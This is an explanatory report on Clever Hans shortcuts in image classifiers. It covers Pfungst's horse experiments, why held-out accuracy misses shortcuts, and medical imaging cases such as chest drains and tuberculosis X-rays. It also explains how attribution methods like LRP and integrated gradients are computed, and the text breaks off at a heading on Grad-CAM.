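# Clever Hans shortcuts in image classifiers and the attribution maps that exposed them

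## What a Clever Hans shortcut is

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to a category, such as "horse" or "pneumonia". Engineers collect pictures that people have labelled, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. The procedure keeps any pattern that helps, including patterns that have nothing to do with the labelled object. If a copyright tag appears mostly on pictures of horses, for example, the program can classify those pictures correctly by the tag. A shortcut is a decision rule like this one, which works on a dataset because of a correlation that may not hold elsewhere. The image feature that a shortcut uses, here the tag, is called the cue. A model whose correct answers depend on a shortcut is called a Clever Hans predictor. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin,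 Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) took the name from a famous case in animal psychology.

### The horse and his questioners

Hans was a Russian trotting horse whose owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, showed him free of charge in a Berlin courtyard. Hans answered questions by tapping a forefoot. Asked to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten, for 9/10. He also appeared to read German, tell the time and name musical notes, and he answered some strangers when von Osten was away. On 12 September 1904, thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the zoo and a physiologist, signed a statement that they could find no trick. Different men had watched von Osten's head, eyes and right hand, and had seen nothing that could serve as a signal.

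Oskar Pfungst, of the Psychological Institute in Berlin, found the explanation in tests later that autumn, which he describes in detail in *Clever Hans* (1911). He too watched the questioners, but he also changed the conditions and counted the correct answers. He first varied whether the questioner knew the number on the card in front of the horse. Hans got 98% of 42 answers right when the questioner knew it, but only 8% of 49 when nobody present could see the card. Pfungst alternated the two conditions, so tiredness or stubbornness in the horse could not explain the gap. He then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials where he could see the questioner and 6% of the 35 where he certainly could not.

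So the horse depended on something he saw, which Pfungst found was the questioner's movements. After asking a question, people lean forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and their heads jerk up very slightly when the taps reach the number they expect. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20 taps, and Hans tapped 20 times.

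Pfungst did not think von Osten had cheated. In his reconstruction, the wooden pins and spoken numbers in the lessons kept changing, but von Osten always moved his body the same way at the last tap, and he gave the horse bread or carrots whenever it stopped tapping at that movement.

Two details that short retellings of the story leave out matter for classifiers. First, new questions and new questioners did not expose Hans, because everyone who got right answers from him gave the same cue. Second, partly removing a cue can badly mislead observers. Von Osten at first agreed only to small blinders, and in 39 of 108 trials with them, nobody could tell whether Hans had looked around the edge. He answered correctly in 72% of those 39 trials. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight would have concluded that he needed no visual cue, and several observers made this mistake.

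### How developers score a classifier

An image classifier takes in a picture as a grid of numbers and outputs a score for each category. Training repeatedly adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, using labelled example images. If a photograph is labelled "cow", the parameters are adjusted so that the cow score goes up. A program could do well on those images by memorising them, so developers test it on others. A held-out test set contains images from the same collection that were not used in training, for example 2,000 photographs set aside at random from an archive of 10,000. An external test set comes from a different source. For example, a model trained on one hospital's X-rays might be tested on another hospital's.

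Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is the simplest score. Medical studies often report the AUC (area under the curve) instead, which is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If a model gives two ill patients 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy ones 0.6 and 0.1, the ill patient scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Chance would give 0.5. Average precision measures how well a model ranks the images of one class, such as horses, above all others. At each horse in the ranking, the fraction of images so far that are horses is recorded, and these fractions are then averaged. If there are two horses, ranked first and third, the result is (1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. All three scores compare outputs with labels, so a right answer counts the same however the model reached it.

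### Why a cue works in one place and fails in another

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave a toy example. They trained a small neural network, a classifier made of layers of simple arithmetic units, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these pictures, based on the object's shape, its number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or its position. The network did very well on new pictures made in the same way. When the objects appeared in other positions, it did no better than random guessing, so it had learned position. The people who set the task expected it to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures singled out shape as the right answer.

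*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which studies a different kind of prediction task, gives a formal definition. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but once the model is in use, it carries no such information. Whether a cue is spurious therefore depends on both the training data and the setting where the model is used. For example, grass is a fair sign of a cow in a collection of farm photographs, but it doesn't help identify a cow on a beach, and classifiers do get such images wrong.

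Some of these correlations exist in the world, as cows do mostly stand on grass. Others come from how people collected the images, such as one clinic's camera or one agency's tag. Either way, a random split copies the correlation into the held-out set. A stronger correlation can even improve the held-out score. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained models to find effusion, a build-up of fluid, in chest X-rays. They then dropped some patients from the data so that those with effusion were on average 11 years older than those without, compared with an original gap of about three years. The mean AUC rose from 0.882 to 0.901.

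In other data, the correlation may disappear or reverse. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, added heavy JPEG compression to some skin-lesion images, more often to the malignant ones, and trained models on the result. They reversed the pattern in the test set, compressing every benign image and no malignant ones. As the correlation between compression and malignancy in the training data grew stronger, the AUC on the reversed test set dropped quickly and fell below chance.

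A copyright tag is clearly a shortcut, but some clues are harder to classify. Age affects the risk of many diseases, and Brown and colleagues point out that removing such information from a model may make it worse at diagnosis. In these cases, they call an effect a shortcut only if it harms fairness between groups of patients without considerably improving performance.

### Presence, detectability and reliance

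A cue can be in the data without a model using it. There are three separate questions: whether the cue is present in the dataset and correlates with the label, whether a model can detect it in the pixels, and whether a particular model relies on it for its answers.

Pavlak and colleagues measure the first two, utility and detectability, separately. Utility is the amount by which knowing the cue reduces uncertainty about the label, or H(Y) − H(Y|A), where Y is the label, A is the cue and H measures uncertainty. For detectability, they train a separate network to predict the cue from the image, then discount whatever that network could have inferred from the label alone. In one experiment they left the images untouched and gave some a fictitious "artifact" tag, more often those of malignant lesions. Without the correction, networks predicted this non-existent artifact well above chance, because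 they could recognise malignancy and guess the tag from it. After the correction, no detectable signal remained. A cue that a model cannot detect does no harm, however well it matches the label. When they used compression too light for their test to detect, the diagnostic models' AUC was practically unchanged.

In real data, too, an attribute can score high on one quantity and low on the other. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, examined a public collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images labelled malignant or benign. Skin colour had a detectability of 0.424 and a utility of 0.000: a network could partly read it from the picture, but it carried no information about the diagnosis. The patient's age was informative (utility 0.035) but hard to read (detectability 0.112). The original height of the image file scored high on both utility (0.050) and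 detectability (0.887), even though every image had first been resized and cropped. Height has no medical meaning, but it can indicate the type of camera or the clinic. From trials with an artificial cue, the team estimated that even a cue with a utility of about 0.05 could lower a model's AUC by roughly 0.2 in the worst case.

Showing that an attribute can be read from an image or from a model's internal features does not establish that the model relies on it. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) reports that a network can tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray almost perfectly in three datasets. That network was trained only to identify sex, so the result shows only that the X-rays contain this information. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) examines a model trained to detect disease. The model's internal features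 separated patients clearly by sex and less plainly by race, but its final disease scores showed no obvious pattern by either. A plot without an obvious pattern is fairly weak evidence that a model ignores an attribute, but it is enough to show that we can't assume a model uses an attribute just because it encodes it.

Brown and colleagues have the better evidence, because they changed how much age information a model held and measured the effect. They compared models whose internal features predicted a patient's age equally well, with an error of about nine years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age when the training data had no link between age and disease, and by 47% when the link was strong. The models therefore differed greatly in fairness despite encoding the same amount of age information.

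*SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for auditing medical models, uses the word "shortcut" differently from this report. It treats a shortcut as present when a model's internal representation carries information about a patient attribute beyond what the label explains. In this report's terms, that is evidence of detectability. It is a reason to test whether the model relies on the attribute, but it doesn't show that the model does.

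### What a map shows, and the order of an audit

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, relevance map or heatmap, gives each pixel or region of an image a score for its part in one prediction. The Bernstein Network's *How intelligent is Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), a press release about the work of Lapuschkin and colleagues, shows a photograph of a train beside its map, where the high scores lie on the rails and not on the train. This suggests that the classifier labels the image "train" because of something that usually accompanies trains. But the map shows only the location of the high scores. It doesn't show whether the lines of the rails, their colour or the gravel between them mattered, or what the classifier would predict without them.

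For that reason, a map comes in the middle of an audit. *Seeing Why* (2026) contains a small example of most of the steps. Its classifier, built on qubits (the units of a quantum computer), sorted pictures into several categories, including leopards. The first step is to doubt the score, and the overall accuracy of 62% could not reveal what the maps later showed. The second step is to compute the maps, which placed the evidence for "leopard" along the top edge of the picture.

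The third step is to survey many maps, because one strange map may be a fluke. For the leopard pictures, a median of 89% of the net evidence lay in a two-pixel-wide border covering 23% of the area. This was because the top row of the leopard pictures was dark, with a mean brightness of 50, compared with 150 in the other categories.

The fourth step is an intervention test: adding, removing or moving the suspected cue and measuring the change in the model's output. Blanking the border cut accuracy on leopards to 10% and overall accuracy to 47%. The researchers then trimmed 4% from every side and retrained, and the border's share of the leopard evidence fell to 17%. The retraining also introduced random cropping, so the trimming may not account for the whole drop. The test pictures had informed the decision to trim, as the paper acknowledges, so they could no longer serve as an independent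 test of the repaired model.

The last step is to check the maps themselves. A map can highlight a cue the model does not rely on (a false alarm) or miss one it does rely on. Faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects what drives the model's output. *Feature salience* (2026) gives reason to worry about it, arguing that explanations follow how conspicuous a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) proposes a simple check, which is to add a white square of five by five pixels to the top-left corner of every car picture in the training set, confirm that the model has come to depend on it, and see whether the maps point to the corner.

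## Why accuracy on held-out images does not rule out a shortcut

A held-out test reveals when a model has memorised its training images, but not when it relies on a shortcut. A random split leaves the shortcut cue correlated with the label in the test set, so relying on the cue both lowers the training error and raises the test score.

Suppose that a marker appears on 90% of the X-rays of ill patients and 5% of the X-rays of healthy ones, and that a developer sets some images aside at random. If 1,000 of these come from ill patients, between about 870 and 930 of them will almost certainly carry the marker. Now take a model that outputs 1 when the marker is present and 0 when it is absent. To find its AUC, compare every ill patient with every healthy one:

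- In 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the pairs, only the ill patient has the marker, so the model ranks the pair correctly.
- In 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of the pairs, only the healthy patient has it, so the model ranks the pair wrongly.
- In the other 14%, both have it or neither does. These are ties, and each counts as half.

The AUC is 0.855 + 0.14/2 = 0.925, although the model has no information about anyone's lungs. A larger test set would only give a more precise estimate of 0.925. At a hospital where the marker is equally common in both groups, the model ranks as many pairs wrongly as correctly, so the AUC is 0.5.

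### Why training favours an easily detected cue

These X-rays also show the disease, and a rule based on the lungs could in principle score above 0.925. Networks often learn to rely on the marker anyway. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to the "principle of least effort" in linguistics, by which speakers shorten "airplane" to "plane". A network's design partly determines which rules are easy for it to learn. Their star-and-moon network learned position, but a convolutional network would not have, because it applies the same small filters all over the image. The loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, also matters. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

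*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that networks can rely entirely on the simplest predictive feature. The researchers joined pairs of pictures so that every image in one class combined a handwritten 0 with a car, and every image in the other combined a 1 with a truck. Either the digit or the vehicle was enough to identify the class. After training, they replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a random image. Replacing the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while replacing the vehicles made no difference. In a separate experiment with artificial data, the networks used only the simplest feature, even though it could support at most 95% accuracy and the more complex ones could support 100%.

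*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) qualifies this result. It isolates the strongest components of networks trained on the same digit-and-vehicle task and reports that these do respond to the vehicles. A model may therefore contain some information about the object even when its answers depend on the cue.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how well it predicts the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. They generated images containing a square and a circle, each with a colour that partly predicted the class. When the circle was much larger than the square, a standard network relied on the circle more than a statistically optimal classifier would, even if the circle's colour was the less reliable predictor.

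Their theory describes the trade-off in a simplified two-layer network, using each feature's availability *a* and a number μ that grows with its predictivity. A purely linear network shows no bias towards available features. With ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product *a*μ. A feature that indicates the right class 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, compared with about 0.52 for one that does so 70% of the time. By this formula, the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature is about two and a half times as available. The proof involves several approximations, so the exact figure won't carry over to a real X-ray model. But a bright marker that always looks the same is plausibly much more available than a faint shadow in a lung.

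In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyze training on a task where the correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is useful alone. A third input, the cue, agrees with the label in most examples. They prove that a small network learns the cue first, and exponentially fast. Once the network gets most examples right by a wide margin, little error remains to correct, so it learns the true rule more slowly. If exceptions to the cue are rare enough, the network ends up right on almost every example where the cue agrees with the label and wrong on almost every exception. This happens even with enough data to have learned the true rule if the cue had been absent. For weaker correlations, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule too, but without forgetting the cue.

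Collecting more images of the same kind may or may not help. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, which consists of a rule plus a list of corrections. On this account, a simple shortcut with exceptions needs a longer list of corrections as the data grow, until a more complex rule gives a shorter total description. If the shortcut has no exceptions, this never happens. More data can also do harm, because the shortest description may then include a complex cue that is just as unreliable.

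### Why splitting by patient is not enough

Medical collections often contain several images of the same patient. A random split can put some of them in the training set and others in the test set, so a model can score well by recognising the patient. For magnetic resonance images, *More slices, less truth* reports that published models usually exceed 95% accuracy when tested on randomly chosen images, but reach 60–90% when tested on patients who were not in the training set. Developers can't separate patients this way if the collection has no patient identifiers. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* describes a classifier trained on such a collection that made no errors on its internal test set, and warns that this score may reflect leakage or hidden confounding.

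Splitting by patient solves this problem, but it can't remove a cue that all of a hospital's patients share. Suppose two hospitals contribute 1,000 patients each, of whom 300 are ill at the first and 50 at the second. A model that calls every patient at the first hospital ill and every patient at the second healthy has an AUC of about 0.72 on the combined data, but only 0.5 within either hospital. The pneumonia study discussed in the section on medical images found a real case of this.

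Cleaning the images may not remove the hospital's traces either. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) worked with 5,997 breast-screening cases from Newfoundland and Labrador, 149 of them suspicious. They split the data by patient and got an AUC of 0.737. When they added abnormal cases from two public collections to the training set and kept the test set the same, the AUC fell to between 0.620 and 0.644. The same processing had cropped every image to the breast, blanked out the background with its labels and markers, and rescaled the brightness, but a classifier could still identify almost perfectly which of the three collections each image came from.

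Every normal image in the enlarged training set came from Newfoundland and Labrador, so any training image from elsewhere was abnormal. That makes a shortcut likely, but the evidence that the model relied on it is incomplete. A model that relied mainly on the source should have scored very highly on test sets that included abnormal cases from the other collections, but the gains on those sets were only modest.

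### Recognising which dataset an image came from

Researchers have known since at least 2011 that image collections carry recognisable signatures. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to name which of 12 popular collections an image came from, using 1,000 images from each. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% by chance. Differences in subject matter did not fully explain this. When the researchers cropped images from five of the collections to show only cars, the classifier still named the source correctly 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. Side views were especially common in one collection, for example, and racing cars in another.

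They also tested car classifiers on collections other than the one each was trained on. Mean average precision was 53.4% when the training and test images came from the same collection, and 27.5% on the other collections. The drop varied widely, from 96.9% to 26.7% for a classifier trained on Caltech-101 but only from 35.2% to 32.6% for one trained on PASCAL. Anyone choosing between these two by their held-out scores would have picked the one that did worse on other collections.

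Larger and more varied collections have not removed the signatures. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a modern network on a million images from each of three web collections. It identified the source of new images with 84.7% accuracy, where chance is 33.3%. A tiny network with 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. As a control, the researchers drew several "datasets" at random from a single collection, and the networks learned no general pattern that separated them.

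Liu and He thought the networks had picked up differences in content. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, attribute much of the result to image size. The three collections have different typical resolutions, and resizing every picture to a common format leaves slight traces of the original resolution. Networks also did well on computer-generated images that had no meaningful content, only these traces. When Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped the real images by content, the groups matched the source collections at close to chance level. Their method could miss subtle differences in content, but the explanation hardly matters to someone auditing a classifier, because a trace of resizing can serve as a cue just as well as a racing car can.

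Chest X-ray datasets can also be told apart, although their images look far more uniform than web photographs. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) repeated the experiment on open X-ray collections and found recognisable signatures. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) told four of the largest collections apart almost perfectly, even though they used only X-rays taken from the same direction. Each of the four comes from a single hospital or health system, so a held-out set from any of them has the same signature as its training set.

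### Drug-resistant tuberculosis in an unseen country

Karki, Kantipudi and colleagues (2022) give a medical example of this problem in *Generalization Challenges in Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis Detection from Chest X-rays*. Their group had earlier used cross-validation to report an AUC of 0.85 for telling drug-resistant from drug-sensitive tuberculosis on chest X-rays. Cross-validation divides the data into several parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the others. In this case, every part contained the same mixture of countries.

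The new study set aside all the images from Belarus before training. The best AUC was 0.79 in cross-validation on the other countries, but 0.65 on 236 patients from Belarus. When Georgia was held out instead, the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.52, which is close to guessing. The study used one image per patient, so repeated patients can't explain the gap.

They then trained the same type of network to name the country an X-ray came from, and it was right 85.7% of the time. Evening out the brightness of the images lowered this only to 82.6%. A classifier that used radiologists' written findings, such as nodules and cavities, was right 35.2% of the time, so the images carried much more information about the country than those findings did. The country was also a useful clue to the label, because each country had contributed patients to suit its own research and the proportion of drug-resistant cases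 differed as a result.

This shows that the cue was present and detectable. Tests that removed medical information give better evidence of reliance on it. A classifier given only measurements from outside the lungs scored 74.5% in cross-validation, better than one given measurements from the lungs, but it scored 62.8% on Belarus. With severely corrupted images, the network's AUC in cross-validation stayed above 0.60, but when the team shuffled all the pixels at random, its AUC on Belarus was 0.50.

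Blanking out everything except the lungs narrowed the gap between the cross-validation AUC and the Belarus AUC from 0.18 (0.73 versus 0.55) to 0.14. The remaining gap means that the problem was not confined to the edges of the image. There may also be little real signal in the images, in which case even a modestly predictive shortcut could outperform it. The drug-resistance label comes from a laboratory test, not from the image, and the organisers of an earlier competition on a similar task with CT scans dropped the task after concluding that images alone were not enough.

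### What an external test can show

The tuberculosis result depended on holding out a country where the cues no longer predicted the diagnosis. The marker example shows how much accuracy depends on the choice of test images. Every row below uses the same model, which responds only to the marker.

| Test images | Ill patients with marker | Healthy patients with marker | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital, new patients | 90% | 5% | 0.925 |
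| Other hospital, same habit | 90% | 5% | 0.925 |
| Other hospital, weaker habit | 60% | 30% | 0.65 |
| Other hospital, no link | 40% | 40% | 0.50 |
| Other hospital, opposite habit | 5% | 90% | 0.075 |

An external test therefore reveals a shortcut only if the correlation weakens or breaks in the new data. A stable score is reassuring to the extent that the two sources differ in the cues a shortcut could use, and some shortcuts in the COVID-19 detectors discussed later survived external testing. Sources can also share labelling errors. Two of Rafferty and Rajan's four collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, come from hospitals on opposite sides of the United States, but the same software labelled both from radiologists' reports. In one example, it labelled a patient as having pneumonia although the report said there was no sign of it. If a model has learned to reproduce the software's regular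 mistakes, a test on the other collection will count them as correct.

A drop in the score is also ambiguous. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven types of network on each of the four collections and found substantial drops on the others. Shortcuts could cause these drops, but so could different scanners, sicker patients or different labelling. The score alone isn't enough to distinguish between these causes or to identify the cue behind a shortcut.

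Even so, many studies have not taken this step. Karki and colleagues cite a review by Harris and colleagues of tuberculosis detection on chest X-rays, in which 80% of the published work either used the same databases for training and testing or did not specify the testing databases. The review covers one disease and is several years old, so its figure can't be taken as the current rate for medical imaging as a whole.

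### Chest drains and the limits of subgroup scores

Dividing the original test set into the right subgroups can sometimes reveal a shortcut. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. The tube is clearly visible on an X-ray, but doctors insert it only after they have diagnosed the condition.

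The model's overall AUC was 0.87, in line with published results. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. He labelled the drains in the test set by hand, and the team found an AUC of 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The gap did not show in the overall figure because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains. Patients with drains were already being treated, so the model did worst on the untreated patients, whose lives might depend on the diagnosis.

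The gap alone doesn't prove that the model relied on drains, since untreated collapses might also be harder to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) gives further evidence. Models for the same condition had performed differently on men and women, and drains were not equally common in the two groups. When the researchers balanced the data to make drains equally common, the performance difference went from highly significant to not statistically significant.

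In the marker example, subgroup scores would expose the shortcut. The model gives the same output for every patient whose image has the marker, so its AUC in that group is 0.5, and the same is true for images without it. But these scores can be calculated only if someone has recorded which images have the marker. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* explicitly requires that the information identifying a subgroup be available. Hospital records usually include age and sex, but they are much less likely to mention a tube, a ruler or a slight difference in image processing. The informative group can also be small. Only 10% of the ill patients in the example lack the marker, so a test set with 50 ill patients would contain about five without it.

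Subgroups also overlap, so a low score for one group may come from something else that is common in it. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, notes that researchers usually score race, age and imaging features one at a time, although they are related. After adjusting for these links, the study found no significant association between race or breast density and missed abnormalities, but density did affect false alarms.

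Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find the groups without labels, by clustering the test images according to the model's internal features and comparing the clusters' error rates. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On X-rays of bones and joints, it failed to separate images containing metal hardware, which made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a reason to expect such failures. Training pushes a network to discard variation that doesn't help with its task, so a technical difference that causes errors may leave little trace in the features used for clustering. Even when clustering finds a high-error group, a person still has to look at the images and work out what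 they have in common.

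## Computing an attribution map and knowing what it measures

An attribution map can make it easier to work out what a group of images has in common by narrowing the search to part of each image. But attribution methods measure different things. For the same model and image, one correctly implemented method can give a copyright tag a high score while another gives it zero.

### A tag, a horse and two simple models

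A toy model has two inputs, the brightness t of a tag and the strength h of a horse's outline. Its score for "horse" is f = 3t + h, so an image with t = 1 and h = 2 scores 5.

An input's gradient is the rate at which the score changes when that input changes slightly. Here it is 3 for the tag and 1 for the horse. An input's contribution is the part of the score that comes from it. Here the tag contributes 3 and the horse contributes 2. The model is therefore three times as sensitive to the tag as to the horse, but the tag supplies only 60% of the score. Hiding the tag (setting t to 0) lowers the score by 3, and hiding the horse lowers it by 2. These effects equal the contributions because the model adds its weighted inputs.

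In an image without a tag, t = 0, so the tag's contribution is zero and hiding it changes nothing. The model depends on tags just as much, since adding one would still raise the score by 3, but only the gradient shows this.

The second model is f = min(t + h, 1). Its score rises with the two inputs but never goes above 1. At t = h = 1, a slight change in either input leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero. Hiding only the tag or only the horse also leaves the score at 1, because the other is enough by itself, but hiding both lowers it to 0. Integrated gradients, explained below, handles this case by raising both inputs together from zero. Each input's gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so each gets an attribution of 0.5.

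Large networks often behave like this second model. Once they are confident of an answer, small changes make little difference, which researchers call saturation.

### Gradients

The simplest attribution map shows how strongly the score f of one class responds to a small change in each pixel's value x_i, measured as |∂f/∂x_i|. A program computes the score in one forward pass through the network, then gets the values for all the pixels in one backward pass, much as it does in training. A colour pixel gets separate values for red, green and blue, which the program combines, for example by keeping the largest.

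Such maps are usually speckled because the gradient in deep networks can change abruptly between nearly identical images, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. SmoothGrad, a common remedy, adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradients. The maps look cleaner, but the user has to choose how much noise to add, and more noise means less local detail.

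A method called gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value to get a rough estimate of the pixel's contribution. This gives the right answer for the first model above (3 and 2) but zero for both inputs of the second. It also gives zero to any pixel whose value is 0, and the colour that 0 represents depends on how the developer prepares the images. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 13 attribution methods, follows the usual practice of subtracting a standard average colour from every image, so 0 represents a medium grey instead of black.

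### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced a way to divide the score itself among the pixels. As Lapuschkin and colleagues put it, LRP explains a function's output and not its local variation. It has four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and record the output, or activation, of every unit.
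2. Give the output unit for the chosen class a "relevance" equal to its score.
3. Pass each unit's relevance back to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them fed in.
4. Add up what each unit receives, and repeat layer by layer until the relevance reaches the pixels.

As a formula, the basic rule is

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) R_j

where R_j is the relevance of unit j, and z_ij is what unit i fed into it, namely the activation of i times the weight of the connection. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. This property, called conservation, means that the pixel scores add up to f(x), apart from any share that goes to biases, the constants that units add to their inputs. A positive pixel score is evidence for the class and a negative one is evidence against it.

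Conservation doesn't make a map meaningful. Bach and colleagues give the example of dividing a score in proportion to the absolute size of each input's effect. The shares add up to the score, but they all have the same sign, so evidence against the class looks like evidence for it.

Later researchers devised many other rules. Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, describe the main ones, which can give quite different results. Suppose two units feed 4 and −1 into a third unit, which has a relevance of 3:

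| Rule | First unit gets | Second unit gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (LRP-0) | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 3 | −0.75 | 2.25 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 3.43 | −0.43 | 3 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| z-plus | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Flat | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator, which absorbs weak and contradictory relevance. The number is typically about 0.01, so the table exaggerates its effect. The gamma rule favours positive inputs, and the z-plus rule drops negative ones. An auditor who uses z-plus throughout can't see a cue that counts against a class. The flat rule spreads relevance evenly, regardless of activations and weights, which makes the map coarser when the rule is applied near the input.

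Using one LRP rule for the whole network generally gives poor maps. In ReLU networks without biases, the basic rule is equivalent to gradient × input, which is noisy. Anders and colleagues describe a common combination of rules: epsilon for fully connected layers, gamma for convolutional layers and a "box" rule for the first layer, where pixel values have a known minimum and maximum. Their software also merges some neighbouring layers before applying LRP, because the results can depend on how a network is built.

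The second model above shows why. One network could compute min(t + h, 1) as ReLU(t + h) − ReLU(t + h − 1), and another as 1 − ReLU(1 − t − h). Both give the same score for every image. At t = h = 1, the basic rule assigns 0.5 to each input in the first network. In the second, the only unit connected to the inputs outputs zero, so the rule assigns the whole score to the constant 1 and nothing to the inputs. Sarpong and Commey list LRP as unaffected by such differences under its standard rules, but this example supports Anders and colleagues, who treat them as a problem. To reproduce an LRP map, a reader therefore needs to know the rule used for each layer and any changes made to the network beforehand.

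### Integrated and expected gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients as a method that copes with saturation and depends only on a network's inputs and outputs. The user picks a baseline image, b, to represent the absence of information. The program blends the baseline into the real image in small steps, computes the gradient at each step, and multiplies the average gradient of each pixel by the pixel's total change:

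IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫ (∂f/∂x_i) dα

Integrated gradients computes the gradient at blended images b + α(x − b), where x is the real image, b is the baseline, and α runs from 0 to 1. The pixel scores add up to f(x) − f(b), the difference between the model's scores for the two images. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to get within 5% of the exact integral, and they advise adding steps if the sum doesn't match f(x) − f(b) closely enough. Each step needs its own gradient, so a map takes 20 to 300 times as much computation as a plain gradient map, at the same resolution. On a photograph of a diabetic patient's retina, their map highlighted a few small lesions, with positive scores around the rims and negative scores inside.

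Their paper also contains an example in which integrated gradients give no credit to an input the model needs. The model computes f = min(t, h), with a strong tag (t = 3), a faint horse (h = 1) and a baseline of zero. Between the baseline and the image, h is always the smaller input, so it alone determines the score. Integrated gradients therefore give the horse 1 and the tag 0, even though removing the tag would reduce the score to zero. Another method, based on Shapley values from game theory, averages over the orders in which the inputs could be added and gives each input half the score. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these two answers somewhat subjective. In an audit, a zero attribution doesn't rule out reliance on a cue.

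The baseline matters just as much. In the model f = 3t + h, the tag's attribution is 3 × (t − b_t), where b_t is the tag's brightness in the baseline. With t = 1, this is 3 for a black baseline (b_t = 0) but 0 for a white one (b_t = 1). A pixel that is the same in the image and the baseline gets zero, whatever the model does with it. A black baseline therefore gives a black border zero attribution. Using a blurred copy of the image as the baseline doesn't help much, because blurring leaves the inside of a plain border unchanged.

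Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline for object recognition. Sarpong and Commey think a baseline of zeros is almost always wrong for images, and prefer a blurred copy or the average image. No single baseline can reveal every cue, so it is safer to compute maps from at least two that differ in brightness wherever a cue might be.

Expected gradients averages over many baselines, usually drawn at random from the training images, instead of relying on one. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the pixel scores then add up to f(x) minus the model's average output on the baselines. Suppose a quarter of the training images have a tag. In the model f = 3t + h, a tag gets 3 × (1 − 0.25) = 2.25, and a missing tag gets 3 × (0 − 0.25) = −0.75. So even the map of an untagged image can show that the model depends on tags, because the empty corner counts as evidence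 against "horse".

### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

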